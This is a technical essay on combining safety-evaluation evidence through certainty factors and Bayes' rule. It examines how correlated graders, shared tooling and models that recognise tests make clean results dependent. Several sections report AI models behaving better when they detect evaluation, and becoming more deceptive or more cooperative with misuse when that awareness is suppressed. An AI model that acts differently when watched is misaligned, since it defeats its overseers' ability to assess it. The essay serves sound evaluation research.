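MYCIN's first version would have given a very different answer. It pooled the favourable evidence into one measure of belief and the unfavourable evidence into one measure of disbelief, then subtracted the second from the first. Here that gives 0.917 - 0.865 = 0.052, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.05 on the revised scale, so confidence would rise only from 50% to 51.3%. Adams had singled out this subtraction as the point where MYCIN departed from standard probability theory.

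Bill van Melle, a member of the MYCIN team, replaced the subtraction with the present formula for mixed evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives two reasons: storing belief and disbelief separately for every hypothesis used computing resources, and a single negative finding could overwhelm any number of positive ones. For example, eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring the measure of belief to 0.999. If one rule with a strength of 0.8 then counted against the hypothesis, subtraction left 0.199. MYCIN ignored conclusions below 0.2 when it applied further rules, so it would have dropped a hypothesis that almost all the evidence supported. The team found that this occasionally led to wrong inferences.

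Van Melle's formula gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.995. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because a CF of 0.999 is a ratio of 1,000, a CF of -0.8 is a ratio of 0.2, and their product, 200, corresponds to a CF of about 0.995. The revision makes less difference when the evidence is weaker. For CFs of 0.55 and -0.5, subtraction gives 0.05 and van Melle's formula gives 0.1.

All systems built with EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN, used the new formula from about 1977. Van Melle introduced it for practical reasons, and Heckerman showed only in the 1980s that it matched Bayes' rule exactly. The old method's mistake is easy to repeat informally by assuming that "strong evidence for" and "strong evidence against" cancel out, because two results that look equally strong near the ends of the CF scale can differ several-fold in likelihood ratio.

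### Many weak results

Mitch Model, who was working on a different program, pointed out another property of the formula to the MYCIN team. When many rules support the same hypothesis, the combined CF approaches 1 quickly, even if each rule is weak. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that some fields would need a damping factor to slow this, but the team never built one because the problem didn't become serious in MYCIN's field.

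The same source adds that PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, escaped the problem because it used likelihood ratios, which have no upper limit. That is true of the ratios but not of the probabilities an assessor calculates from them. Suppose every safe model passes a test and so do nine in ten unsafe ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.11 and a CF of 0.1, which is almost no evidence. Here is what happens when a model passes many such tests:

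| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio | CF | Confidence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.100 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 0.651 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 8.23 | 0.878 | 89.2% |
| 30 | 23.6 | 0.958 | 95.9% |
| 50 | 194 | 0.995 | 99.5% |

Naive Bayesian updating, which multiplies the likelihood ratios as if the results were conditionally independent, reaches near-certainty just as fast. An unsafe model would fail about five of the 50 tests on average, and if the tests are independent, it would pass all of them only about once in 200 times. Near-certainty is then justified, and a damping factor would discard good evidence.

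Shortliffe and Buchanan felt that favourable evidence reached certainty too quickly. Heckerman suggests that they may have had another scale in mind. He describes a family of valid CF scales on which, at the extreme, the combined CF is the largest of the individual ones. On one of the milder scales in this family, a clean result in the worked case has a CF of 0.49, and three clean results have a combined CF of 0.65. These values look more modest, but the likelihood ratio for the three results is still 41.5 and the posterior from even odds is still 97.6%. An assessor who finds 97.6% too high has to question the pass rates, the prior or the independence of the results, because changing the scale doesn't change the posterior.

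### The assumption behind both methods

A version of the multiplication rule holds for any two results, dependent or not. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 2013) gives the joint likelihood ratio as the ratio for the first result times the ratio for the second result given the first. For a benchmark and an audit, the assessor would need to know how often safe and unsafe models that passed the benchmark also pass the audit. If the two results are conditionally independent, the assessor can use the audit's ordinary pass rates instead.

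The assumption has two parts, one for each possible state of the claim:

$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid \text{claim true}) = P(r_1 \mid \text{claim true}) \times P(r_2 \mid \text{claim true})$$

$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid \text{claim false}) = P(r_1 \mid \text{claim false}) \times P(r_2 \mid \text{claim false})$$

With three results, each side has three factors. In the worked case, 72.9% of safe models and 1.76% of unsafe ones pass all three evaluations. Most of the combined evidence comes from that 1.76%. An assessor who has measured only the separate pass rates gets this figure by calculating 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, not by measuring how many unsafe models pass all three.

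Certainty factors (CFs) had a reputation for avoiding the independence assumption. Schocken found that people thought them suitable for realistically complicated problems because independence did not appear in the calculus. He called this a misconception. Whether two findings are independent is a fact about the world, and changing the notation does not alter it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, likewise conclude that CFs and similar schemes "merely obscured the assumptions".

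Attaching a fixed CF to a rule assumes independence. MYCIN applied the same CF regardless of what else had already been found about the patient, which is justified only if the other findings do not change the strength of this one. Schocken wondered why CF programs performed so well when few real problems meet this condition. One of his explanations is that experienced builders broke problems into smaller steps with intermediate conclusions, which made the remaining evidence more nearly independent.

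Independence is usually harder to satisfy when the claim is false. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat plume. These may be independent for each type of aircraft, but they cannot also be independent for "any type except this one", which is a mixture of fast and slow, large and small. "Not safe" also covers a mixture of models, and an unsafe model that recognises the benchmark as a test may well recognise the audit as one too.

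### A comparison on pathology cases

Heckerman tested how much the choice of method matters in practice using Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph-node diseases from biopsies. The idea came from an informal trial in which the developers switched the program from a method based on Dempster-Shafer theory, another way to combine evidence, to Bayes' theorem without telling their expert pathologist. The pathologist soon asked what they had done and called the result fantastic.

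Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, describes the formal study, which dates from the 1980s. It compared three ways of turning the same expert probabilities into a ranking of diseases:

- Simple Bayes assumed that the findings were conditionally independent given each disease.
- Odds-likelihood updating multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease separately, as the CF formula does in effect, and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. It therefore also assumed independence given that the patient did not have the disease.
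- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method took the probability of a disease given each single finding and combined these probabilities with MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence.

Heckerman drew 26 difficult cases at random from a library of referrals, with no diagnosis repeated. A pathology resident recorded the findings. The expert estimated the probability of each disease from those findings, then rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without being told which method produced it. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the findings confused the expert and led two of the methods to rule out every disease. He also calculated the harm from each method's wrong diagnoses in micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death).

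| Method | Mean expert rating | Best diagnosis chosen, of 24 cases | Average harm from diagnostic error, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The naive Dempster-Shafer method did far worse on both measures. Its extra harm, compared with simple Bayes, was equivalent to about a 1 in 100 chance of death per patient. The method mistakenly treated posterior probabilities as CFs, so it counted the prior again with every finding. In the worked case, the same mistake would combine three values of 0.776 into 0.989, when the correct posterior is 0.976. The method also ignored evidence against a disease, even a finding that ruled it out, and Heckerman suspected that this did more damage than counting the prior repeatedly.

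The comparison between simple Bayes and the CF-like method is less clear. Heckerman and colleagues later reported that simple Bayes was more accurate, meaning that it agreed better with the expert. But the two methods caused the same harm, and the difference in ratings had a significance level of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One pathologist gave all the ratings and had also supplied the program's probabilities. Because the program calculated the likelihood ratios from those probabilities, the study tested the combination rule, not how well experts can estimate CFs directly. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields.

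The ratings differ for a mathematical reason that applies only when there are more than two diseases. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first and produce a certain kind of finding with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. As such findings accumulate, simple Bayes gives the disease with 0.8 a probability approaching one. Odds-likelihood updating compares each disease with the average of the other two, so the findings also favour the disease with 0.6, and after rescaling, each of the two approaches a probability of one half. This discrepancy can't arise for a claim that is either true or false, such as a safety claim, so there simple Bayes and the CF formula give the same answer.

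In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood output. Pathfinder's developers had merged findings that obviously depended on each other, such as the size and the distribution of dead tissue, but subtler dependencies remained. Heckerman thinks simple Bayes counted some of the evidence more than once in these cases, which made its output too confident. Odds-likelihood updating also overcounted, but it tends to blur the differences between diseases, which partly hid the error. It does not have this accidental protection when there are only two possibilities, safe and not safe.

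## Finding out whether results share a cause

The 97.6% confidence in the worked case depends on the assumption that unsafe models that pass one evaluation are no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next. An assessor can check this assumption one pair of results at a time.

### One question for each pair

Suppose the model is unsafe and the benchmark came back clean. Does that make a clean red-team report more likely? The assessor is comparing two probabilities:

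$$P(\text{red team clean} \mid \text{unsafe, benchmark clean}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{red team clean} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

In the worked case the second probability is 0.26, so 26 out of 100 unsafe models pass the benchmark. If the results are conditionally independent, about seven of those 26 also get a clean red-team report. If both evaluations have the same weakness, the number could be as high as 26.

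The assessor should ask the same question about safe models, but the answer matters much less. Each evaluation raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models, so the share that gets two clean results is 81% if the results are independent, and between 80% and 90% under any form of dependence. For unsafe models, that share is 6.8% if the results are independent, but dependence can put it anywhere from 0 to 26%.

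Three results make three pairs to check. Results can be independent in every pair and still depend on each other as a group, so it is also worth checking whether two clean results together make the third more likely to be clean.

### "Unsafe" covers several faults

Results can be dependent even when the evaluations share no staff, test items or software. In Heckerman's aircraft example, clues that are independent for each type of aircraft become dependent for "any type except this one". Suppose the excluded type is an airliner and the remaining types are small, fast fighters and large, slow transports. If an aircraft of one of the remaining types is fast, it is probably a fighter, and so probably small.

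Heckerman makes an exception for problems where the only possibilities are a single statement and its negation. Although a model is either safe to deploy or not, safety claims don't fit this exception well in practice, because unsafe models differ from one another, as the fighters and transports do. One might give dangerous help after enough persuasion, and another might put hidden flaws in the code it writes.

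The effect of such a mixture is easy to calculate. Let $p_1(f)$ and $p_2(f)$ be the probabilities that a model with fault $f$ passes the first and second evaluation, and assume that the results are independent for each fault. Then

$$P(\text{both clean} \mid \text{unsafe}) = \sum_f P(f \mid \text{unsafe})\, p_1(f)\, p_2(f) = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \text{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

where the bars denote averages over unsafe models. The covariance is positive if the faults that get past one evaluation also tend to get past the other.

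Suppose half of unsafe models have the persuasion fault and half have the coding fault. Each evaluation misses 47% of models with one fault and 5% of models with the other, which averages 26%. If both evaluations are weak on the same fault, 11% of unsafe models get two clean results, and a clean benchmark result raises the chance of a clean red-team report from 26% to 43%. If they are weak on different faults, only 2.4% get two clean results, and a clean benchmark result lowers that chance to 9%. So two evaluations with different blind spots together miss fewer unsafe models than two independent evaluations with the same miss rates. A developer can aim for this by having the red team look for faults the benchmark is likely to miss.

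The pass rate of 0.26 in the worked case is also an average over different kinds of unsafe model. Suppose one unsafe model in five recognises tests and passes each with probability 0.9, while the others pass each with probability 0.1. Of 100 unsafe models, 26 then pass the benchmark: 18 of the 20 that recognise tests and eight of the other 80. About 17 of these 26, or 65%, will also get a clean red-team report, compared with 26% if the results were independent.

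### Why correlated scores do not settle it

Good tests correlate even when they share no source of error, because safe models tend to pass all of them. A correlation between two benchmarks, which anyone can calculate from the leaderboard scores of hundreds of models, therefore doesn't by itself show that the results share another cause. In the worked case, if half of all models are safe and the results are conditionally independent, a model that passes the benchmark has a 76% chance of a clean audit, compared with 58% for models in general. The correlation between the two results is 0.42, but it arises entirely because both depend on whether the model is safe, so it is no reason to discount either result.

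If one unsafe model in five recognises tests, the correlation rises to 0.63. However, two independent tests, each passed by only 10% of unsafe models, would correlate at 0.64. A correlation of about 0.6 could therefore come from mediocre tests that share a weakness or from excellent tests that don't.

Recent studies of benchmark scores mostly find one dominant factor, an underlying quantity that all the scores depend on. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) draws 421 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) and 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared.

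Other studies also found that benchmark scores share a large common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the total variance in 10 benchmarks to a single factor, across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% to one factor, but covers only five benchmarks and 19 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second component, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Claude models.

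For a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, general capability is partly what the assessor wants to measure, but it can also be a common cause of the test results. Among models that have the ability, the generally weaker ones are more likely to do badly on every test for it, and doing badly counts as a clean result. Release date is another possible common cause. In Zhu's data, it explained about half the variation in the first factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two benchmarks can agree partly because of the models' ages.

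Even the number of factors depends on the method. Four of Zhu's benchmarks cover paid professional or agentic work, and they did not form a factor of their own. Yet with linear prediction methods, several factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark of this kind slightly better than one factor did. Tree-based methods gave the opposite result.

It helps to remove the effect of general capability before comparing benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks that are meant to test understanding of the physical world. The main component of their scores had a rank correlation of 0.952 with the main component of scores on a separate set of general benchmarks. General capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks, and some pairs no longer looked closely related once it was removed. To do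 the same for safety evaluations, an assessor would need to control for whether the models are safe, which leaderboards do not record.

Direct evidence would have to come from models with known faults, such as ones that researchers trained to misbehave. The developer would run both evaluations on them and count how many pass both. Of 20 unsafe models in the worked case, about five would pass the benchmark. If the results were independent, one or two of those five would also get a clean red-team report, compared with three or four in the example with test recognition. Chance could easily produce that difference, so 20 models would be too few to tell whether the results are independent.

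### Graders that make the same mistakes

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers, and different graders may make the same mistakes. Studies of grading errors compare each verdict with a known correct answer, so they are more relevant to the question about unsafe models than studies of scores are.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli simulated how the panel would vote if the models' errors were independent given the correct label and the item's difficulty. This has the same form as the test for evaluation results, with the correct label in place of "unsafe". In the simulation, a majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on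 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, because a model was counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people, even on items where people were divided. But Kohli found a similar number of effective judges, 2.0, when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

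Using graders from different companies does not reliably make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges built from five small open models with two prompts each had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on the same data set, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-related data set, the correlation was 0.60, so the three counted as 1.37 independent judges.

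Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause. On the first data set, adjusting for how hard the items were for the open models left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged, and the errors of frontier and open models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy for independence. The effective number measures only how much correlation inflates the variance of an average, so it cannot replace the joint pass rate of unsafe models in Bayes' rule.

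The pattern also appears outside grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also tended to agree on wrong answers regardless of who made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of 15 models, a majority vote got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

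Kim and colleagues also used some of these models as judges of the others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This is a concern when a developer uses its earlier models to grade new ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of the report Anthropic published with that model, describes about 2,600 automated audit sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview and a variant of Claude Opus 4.7 probed and scored the new model. Opus 4.7 also summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour. If Opus 4.7 tends to overlook a fault, the audit and the transcript review could both miss it.

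A simple scoring program can also be a common cause. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether open models complied with harmful requests that had different introductions. A keyword-search program found one significant change in 140 comparisons, while a language model judge found 21. Two safety tests scored with that keyword program would probably both miss the other 20.

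### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes results dependent if unsafe models can recognise several of the tests and behave better when they do.

There is good evidence that current models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

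These scores are weak evidence of how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, assuming that the models answer honestly. Unprompted awareness can also differ greatly between tests of the same model. According to the Opus 4.8 critique, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model mentioned being tested in 26.3% of cases in one sabotage evaluation and 1.2% in another.

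Counting such mentions can miss unstated awareness. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant evaluation awareness and does not always verbalise it. The critique reports a similar gap in a related behaviour for Opus 4.8. The model wrote about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the task's purpose, in about 0.1% of training episodes, while an analysis of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of grading in about 5%. Being aware of a grader is much broader than trying to satisfy one, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show why a lack of written comments is weak evidence that a model did not notice a test.

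It is less certain that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. Nayan and colleagues compared a model's behaviour on 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as real or hypothetical. The model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, flatly refused 16.5% of the "real" tasks and 10.7% of the "hypothetical" ones. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% for the plain request, 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. If models simply behaved better when they expected a test, calling the situation real should have raised compliance, but it lowered compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader did. The experiments show that framing changes measured safety, but they don't isolate the effect of expecting a test.

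Anthropic tried a more direct method by suppressing the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness and repeating the tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system prompt, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests, or that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in deployment as well as in tests.

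For Opus 4.8, the same intervention moderately increased unprompted deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. As a check, Anthropic also suppressed meaningless patterns of internal activity. Suppressing one of them reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as the real intervention did, so some of the change in behaviour could come from disturbing the model in general. These findings make it plausible that awareness of being tested improves some test results, but they don't show how often an unsafe model would pass because of it.

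A case from 2025 shows how a model's recognition that it is being tested can undermine several tests at once. Earlier Claude models had faced three families of scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software developer Willison quotes its explanation. The model showed clear signs of recognising the test in all three families. Because the suite consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model often recognised them without mentioning it. Good behaviour in all three families would therefore not have been three independent reasons for confidence.

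More realistic tests can weaken this common cause. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed substantially more evaluation awareness in traditional evaluations than in actual use, while simulated deployment came much closer to actual use. Clean results from a traditional benchmark and a simulated deployment should therefore be more nearly independent than clean results from two traditional benchmarks.

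Making a test more realistic may not stop a model from recognising it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models do not yet perform in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. With an improved set-up, AISI found no research sabotage by any of the models it tested, but when asked, the models could still reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use. The absence of sabotage is evidence of safety only to the extent that the models would behave the same way without clues that they were being tested.

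### Weak prompts, leaked answers and broken environments

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or extra training. If a benchmark team and a red team use the same poor prompts, both may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. For example, one study measured evaluation awareness in every model with the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on GPT-4.1. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and found that the fixed set understated awareness by up to 0.08 on their scale. Anyone who reused the fixed set would have repeated the error. The effect may differ in size for abilities such as hacking, which take more than a yes-or-no answer to demonstrate.

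Leaked test items can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge scores higher and looks more dangerous. It looks safer if its developer has trained it, knowingly or not, on the harmful requests in a refusal benchmark. Every benchmark that draws on those requests can then show the model refusing, even if it would comply with new ones.

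In the cases where researchers measured the effect of leaks, it was small. After finding leaked answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, some of which the models appeared to have seen in training. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 on all the questions and 0.78 on the 414 without signs of leakage, so leaks did not explain why these models failed together. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither case involved a refusal benchmark, where leaks could matter more.

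A broken test environment can make any model look harmless, whatever its real ability. AISI describes a test of cyber ability that staff had accidentally misconfigured so that nobody could have solved it. If a contractor runs the same environment for a developer's own tests and for an outside audit, one mistake can make the model look harmless in both. If the contractor runs it for several developers, the mistake can affect several safety cases.

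Shared software creates a similar risk. AISI built its alignment tests on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. According to the critique of the Opus 4.8 system card, AISI and another outside evaluator, Andon Labs, used Petri to run evaluations of the model similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios. This helps check whether Anthropic ran its tests properly and reported them honestly. But if something in Petri's simulated conversations shows the model that it is being tested, Anthropic's result and the outside result could both be clean for that reason. AISI also ran tests of its own, which deserve more weight as separate evidence.

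### Auditors who rely on the developer

In Heckerman's example, someone hears on radio and television, and reads in a newspaper, that thousands of people have died after the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports seem convincing until the person learns that they all came from one source. An audit based on the developer's own test report has the same weakness. If the developer wrongly reports that the model passed, the audit will probably contain the same mistake.

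Most audits do more than repeat the developer's report but less than a completely new evaluation. An auditor with access to the model can rerun some tests, and one with only the transcripts can regrade them. Rerunning a test could reveal that the developer recorded the wrong result, but not that the test items were too easy. Regrading would reveal careless grading, but not that the model had recognised the test.

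A developer can also rely on its own earlier conclusions. Anthropic did not produce a new risk report for Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Mythos Preview. One critic doubts that this was enough, because Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons. Either way, the low-risk verdicts on the two models are not independent, because an error in the first assessment would also affect the second. An auditor who cited both would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

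### Listing the inputs of every result

An assessor can look for common causes in a few steps:

1. For each result, list everything that went into it: the model version, test items, prompts and tools, test environment, grader, staff and any documents they relied on.
2. Mark every input that appears under more than one result. Trace inputs back to their origin, because two differently named test suites may use the same items.
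3. For each marked input, suppose that the model is unsafe and ask whether a flaw in that input could make the results clean anyway. Start with any input that could make all of them clean at once.

For a developer with a benchmark, a red-team report and an audit, the marked inputs might look like this:

| Shared input | Results that use it | How an unsafe model could come back clean |
|---|---|---|
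| The model itself | All three | It recognises tests and behaves well in them |
| Grading model | Benchmark, red-team report | The grader accepts the same kind of harmful answer in both |
| Prompts and tools | Benchmark, red-team report | Neither team elicits the dangerous ability |
| Developer's test report | Benchmark, audit | The auditor repeats an error in the report |

Some shared inputs do not matter. Two teams may rent computers from the same company, but that probably would not make an unsafe model look safe. Other inputs are easy to separate, for instance by giving the audit a different grader and new test items. The model itself is always a shared input, because every evaluation has to use it. In the worked case it is the only one, and the common cause is that one in five unsafe models can recognise a test.

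## Certainty factors and other belief calculi when results are dependent

In the worked case, one in five unsafe models recognises tests, but MYCIN's formula doesn't include that rate. It combines three CFs of 0.711 into 0.976 whether or not the results share a cause. Bayesian updating that allows for test recognition gives a CF of 0.799, so confidence that starts at 50% should rise to 83.3%, not 97.6%. Several methods are designed to correct for dependence without a full probability model. Some repair the certainty-factor rules, and others replace them with a different belief calculus (a set of rules for combining degrees of belief). On the worked case, they give values from 0.711 to 0.976.

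### Three news reports and one telephone call

Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, introduced the example of Chernobyl news reports that all came from one wire-service story, which was based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow. A listener who learns this should trust the reports much less.

Suppose the radio, television and newspaper reports each have a CF of 0.711. MYCIN's formula combines them into a CF of 0.976. The result doesn't change when the listener learns that all three reports repeat one interview, even though three repetitions can't be better evidence than the interview itself.

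Henrion found that none of the better-known methods of the time could distinguish independent sources from correlated ones, because each had fixed assumptions about dependence. MYCIN, for example, used the weakest condition when a rule had several, as if the conditions overlapped as much as possible, but treated rules that supported the same conclusion as independent. Henrion rejected the claim that non-probabilistic methods avoid such assumptions, because being unable to express dependence doesn't remove it.

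Heckerman traces the error to two principles that MYCIN's rules share with logic. One such rule in logic is "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect". Anyone who knows that two lines are parallel can apply it, however they found out (the principle of detachment) and whatever else they know (the principle of locality). Likewise, a CF rule such as "if the benchmark is clean, the model is safe (0.711)" adds the same support whoever graded the benchmark and whatever the red team found.

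Detachment fails in the Chernobyl example because the combined strength of the three reports depends on where they came from. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, uses two urns to show how locality can fail. The first urn contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. A person holds one of the urns without knowing which, and draws two balls without replacement. The second ball is black. If the first ball was also black, the person must hold the first urn, because the second urn has only one black ball. If the first ball was white, the black ball doubles the odds that the person holds the first urn. The same observation has a CF of 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other, but a rule can have only one CF.

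### Putting dependent results in one rule

MYCIN's builders knew about this problem. In his thesis, whose formal model he and Buchanan published in 1975, Shortliffe required that "dependent pieces of evidence be grouped into single rather than multiple rules". He also called for checking every new rule for improper interactions with existing ones.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces an email exchange from February and March 1976 about Victor Yu's meningitis rules, which gave small CFs to many weak signs. Bill Clancey suspected that the rules belonged together as parts of larger arguments. He believed Yu had kept them apart because covering every combination would take far too many rules. Yu denied ever giving that reason. He considered the signs independent and had separated them to cover subtle clinical situations that the program would otherwise miss.

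Clancey then wrote a memo with a test for whether rules can stay separate. For every combination of rules that could apply together, the expert assigns a CF to a single rule with all their conditions. If that CF differs from the formula's result, the rules are not independent. He tried the test on three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain had a CF of 0.1 for rain, many clouds also had 0.1, and summer had -0.9. With all three together, MYCIN's formula at the time gave -0.71, while Clancey's own judgement was 0.5. Clouds and a forecast of possible rain meant much more to him in summer, when he expected neither. Van Melle's later formula would have given -0.88, which is even further from his judgement.

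An assessor could apply the same test to a benchmark and a red-team report that are both clean but were scored by the same grader. If the combined CF of 0.917 doesn't seem right, the two results belong in one rule.

In the worked case, that rule would be "if the benchmark, red-team report and audit are all clean, the model is safe (0.799)". The assessor also needs a rule for every other combination of clean results and alarms, which makes eight rules for three evaluations and 1,024 for ten. MYCIN's builders adopted CFs partly to avoid this kind of growth. The assessor can use fewer rules by grouping only the results that depend on each other. If ten evaluations fall into two unrelated groups of five, 64 rules are enough.

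The grouped rule also has to replace the three separate rules. If they stay, all four apply and the CF rises to 0.995. The assessor still has to supply the 0.799, and grouping identifies which judgement to make without helping to make it.

### Adding an intermediate claim

Another repair puts an intermediate claim between the results and the conclusion. In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson, who likes practical jokes, phones to say that he can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Holmes decides to call Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable despite occasional drinking problems. Watson's report supports the claim that the alarm is sounding with a CF of 0.5, and Gibbons's report would support it with a CF of 0.9. The alarm supports the conclusion that there is a burglary with a CF of 0.99.

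If Mrs Gibbons also reports the alarm, the two reports combine into a CF of 0.95 for the alarm. MYCIN then multiplies this by 0.99, the CF of the rule linking the alarm to a burglary, which gives a CF of 0.94 for the burglary. Heckerman calls this step serial combination. The reports are not independent given a burglary, since both neighbours are reacting to the same alarm, but they can be independent once Holmes knows whether the alarm is sounding.

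For the three evaluations, the intermediate claim is "behaviour under test is safe". All safe models meet it, and so do the unsafe models that recognise tests. The calculation has four steps:

1. A model whose behaviour under test is safe gets a clean result with probability 0.9, and any other model with probability 0.1. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the intermediate claim and a CF of 1 - 1/9, or 0.889.
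2. Three clean results together have a CF of 1 - (1/9)³, or 0.9986, for the intermediate claim.
3. The intermediate claim is true of every safe model and of one in five unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio for the main claim is 1/0.2, or 5, which is a CF of 0.8.
4. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.9986, or 0.799.

This equals the Bayesian value exactly. Let $a$ be the probability of the three results if behaviour under test is safe, $b$ their probability if it is not, and $q$ the share of unsafe models that behave safely under test. A safe model then produces the results with probability $a$, and an unsafe one with probability $qa + (1-q)b$. The CF of the results for the main claim is

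$$CF = 1 - \frac{qa + (1-q)b}{a} = (1-q)\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

The first factor is the CF from step 3 and the second is the CF from step 2. The match is exact only because every safe model behaves safely under test. If 5% of safe models did not, the product for a single clean result would be 0.702 instead of the correct 0.698.

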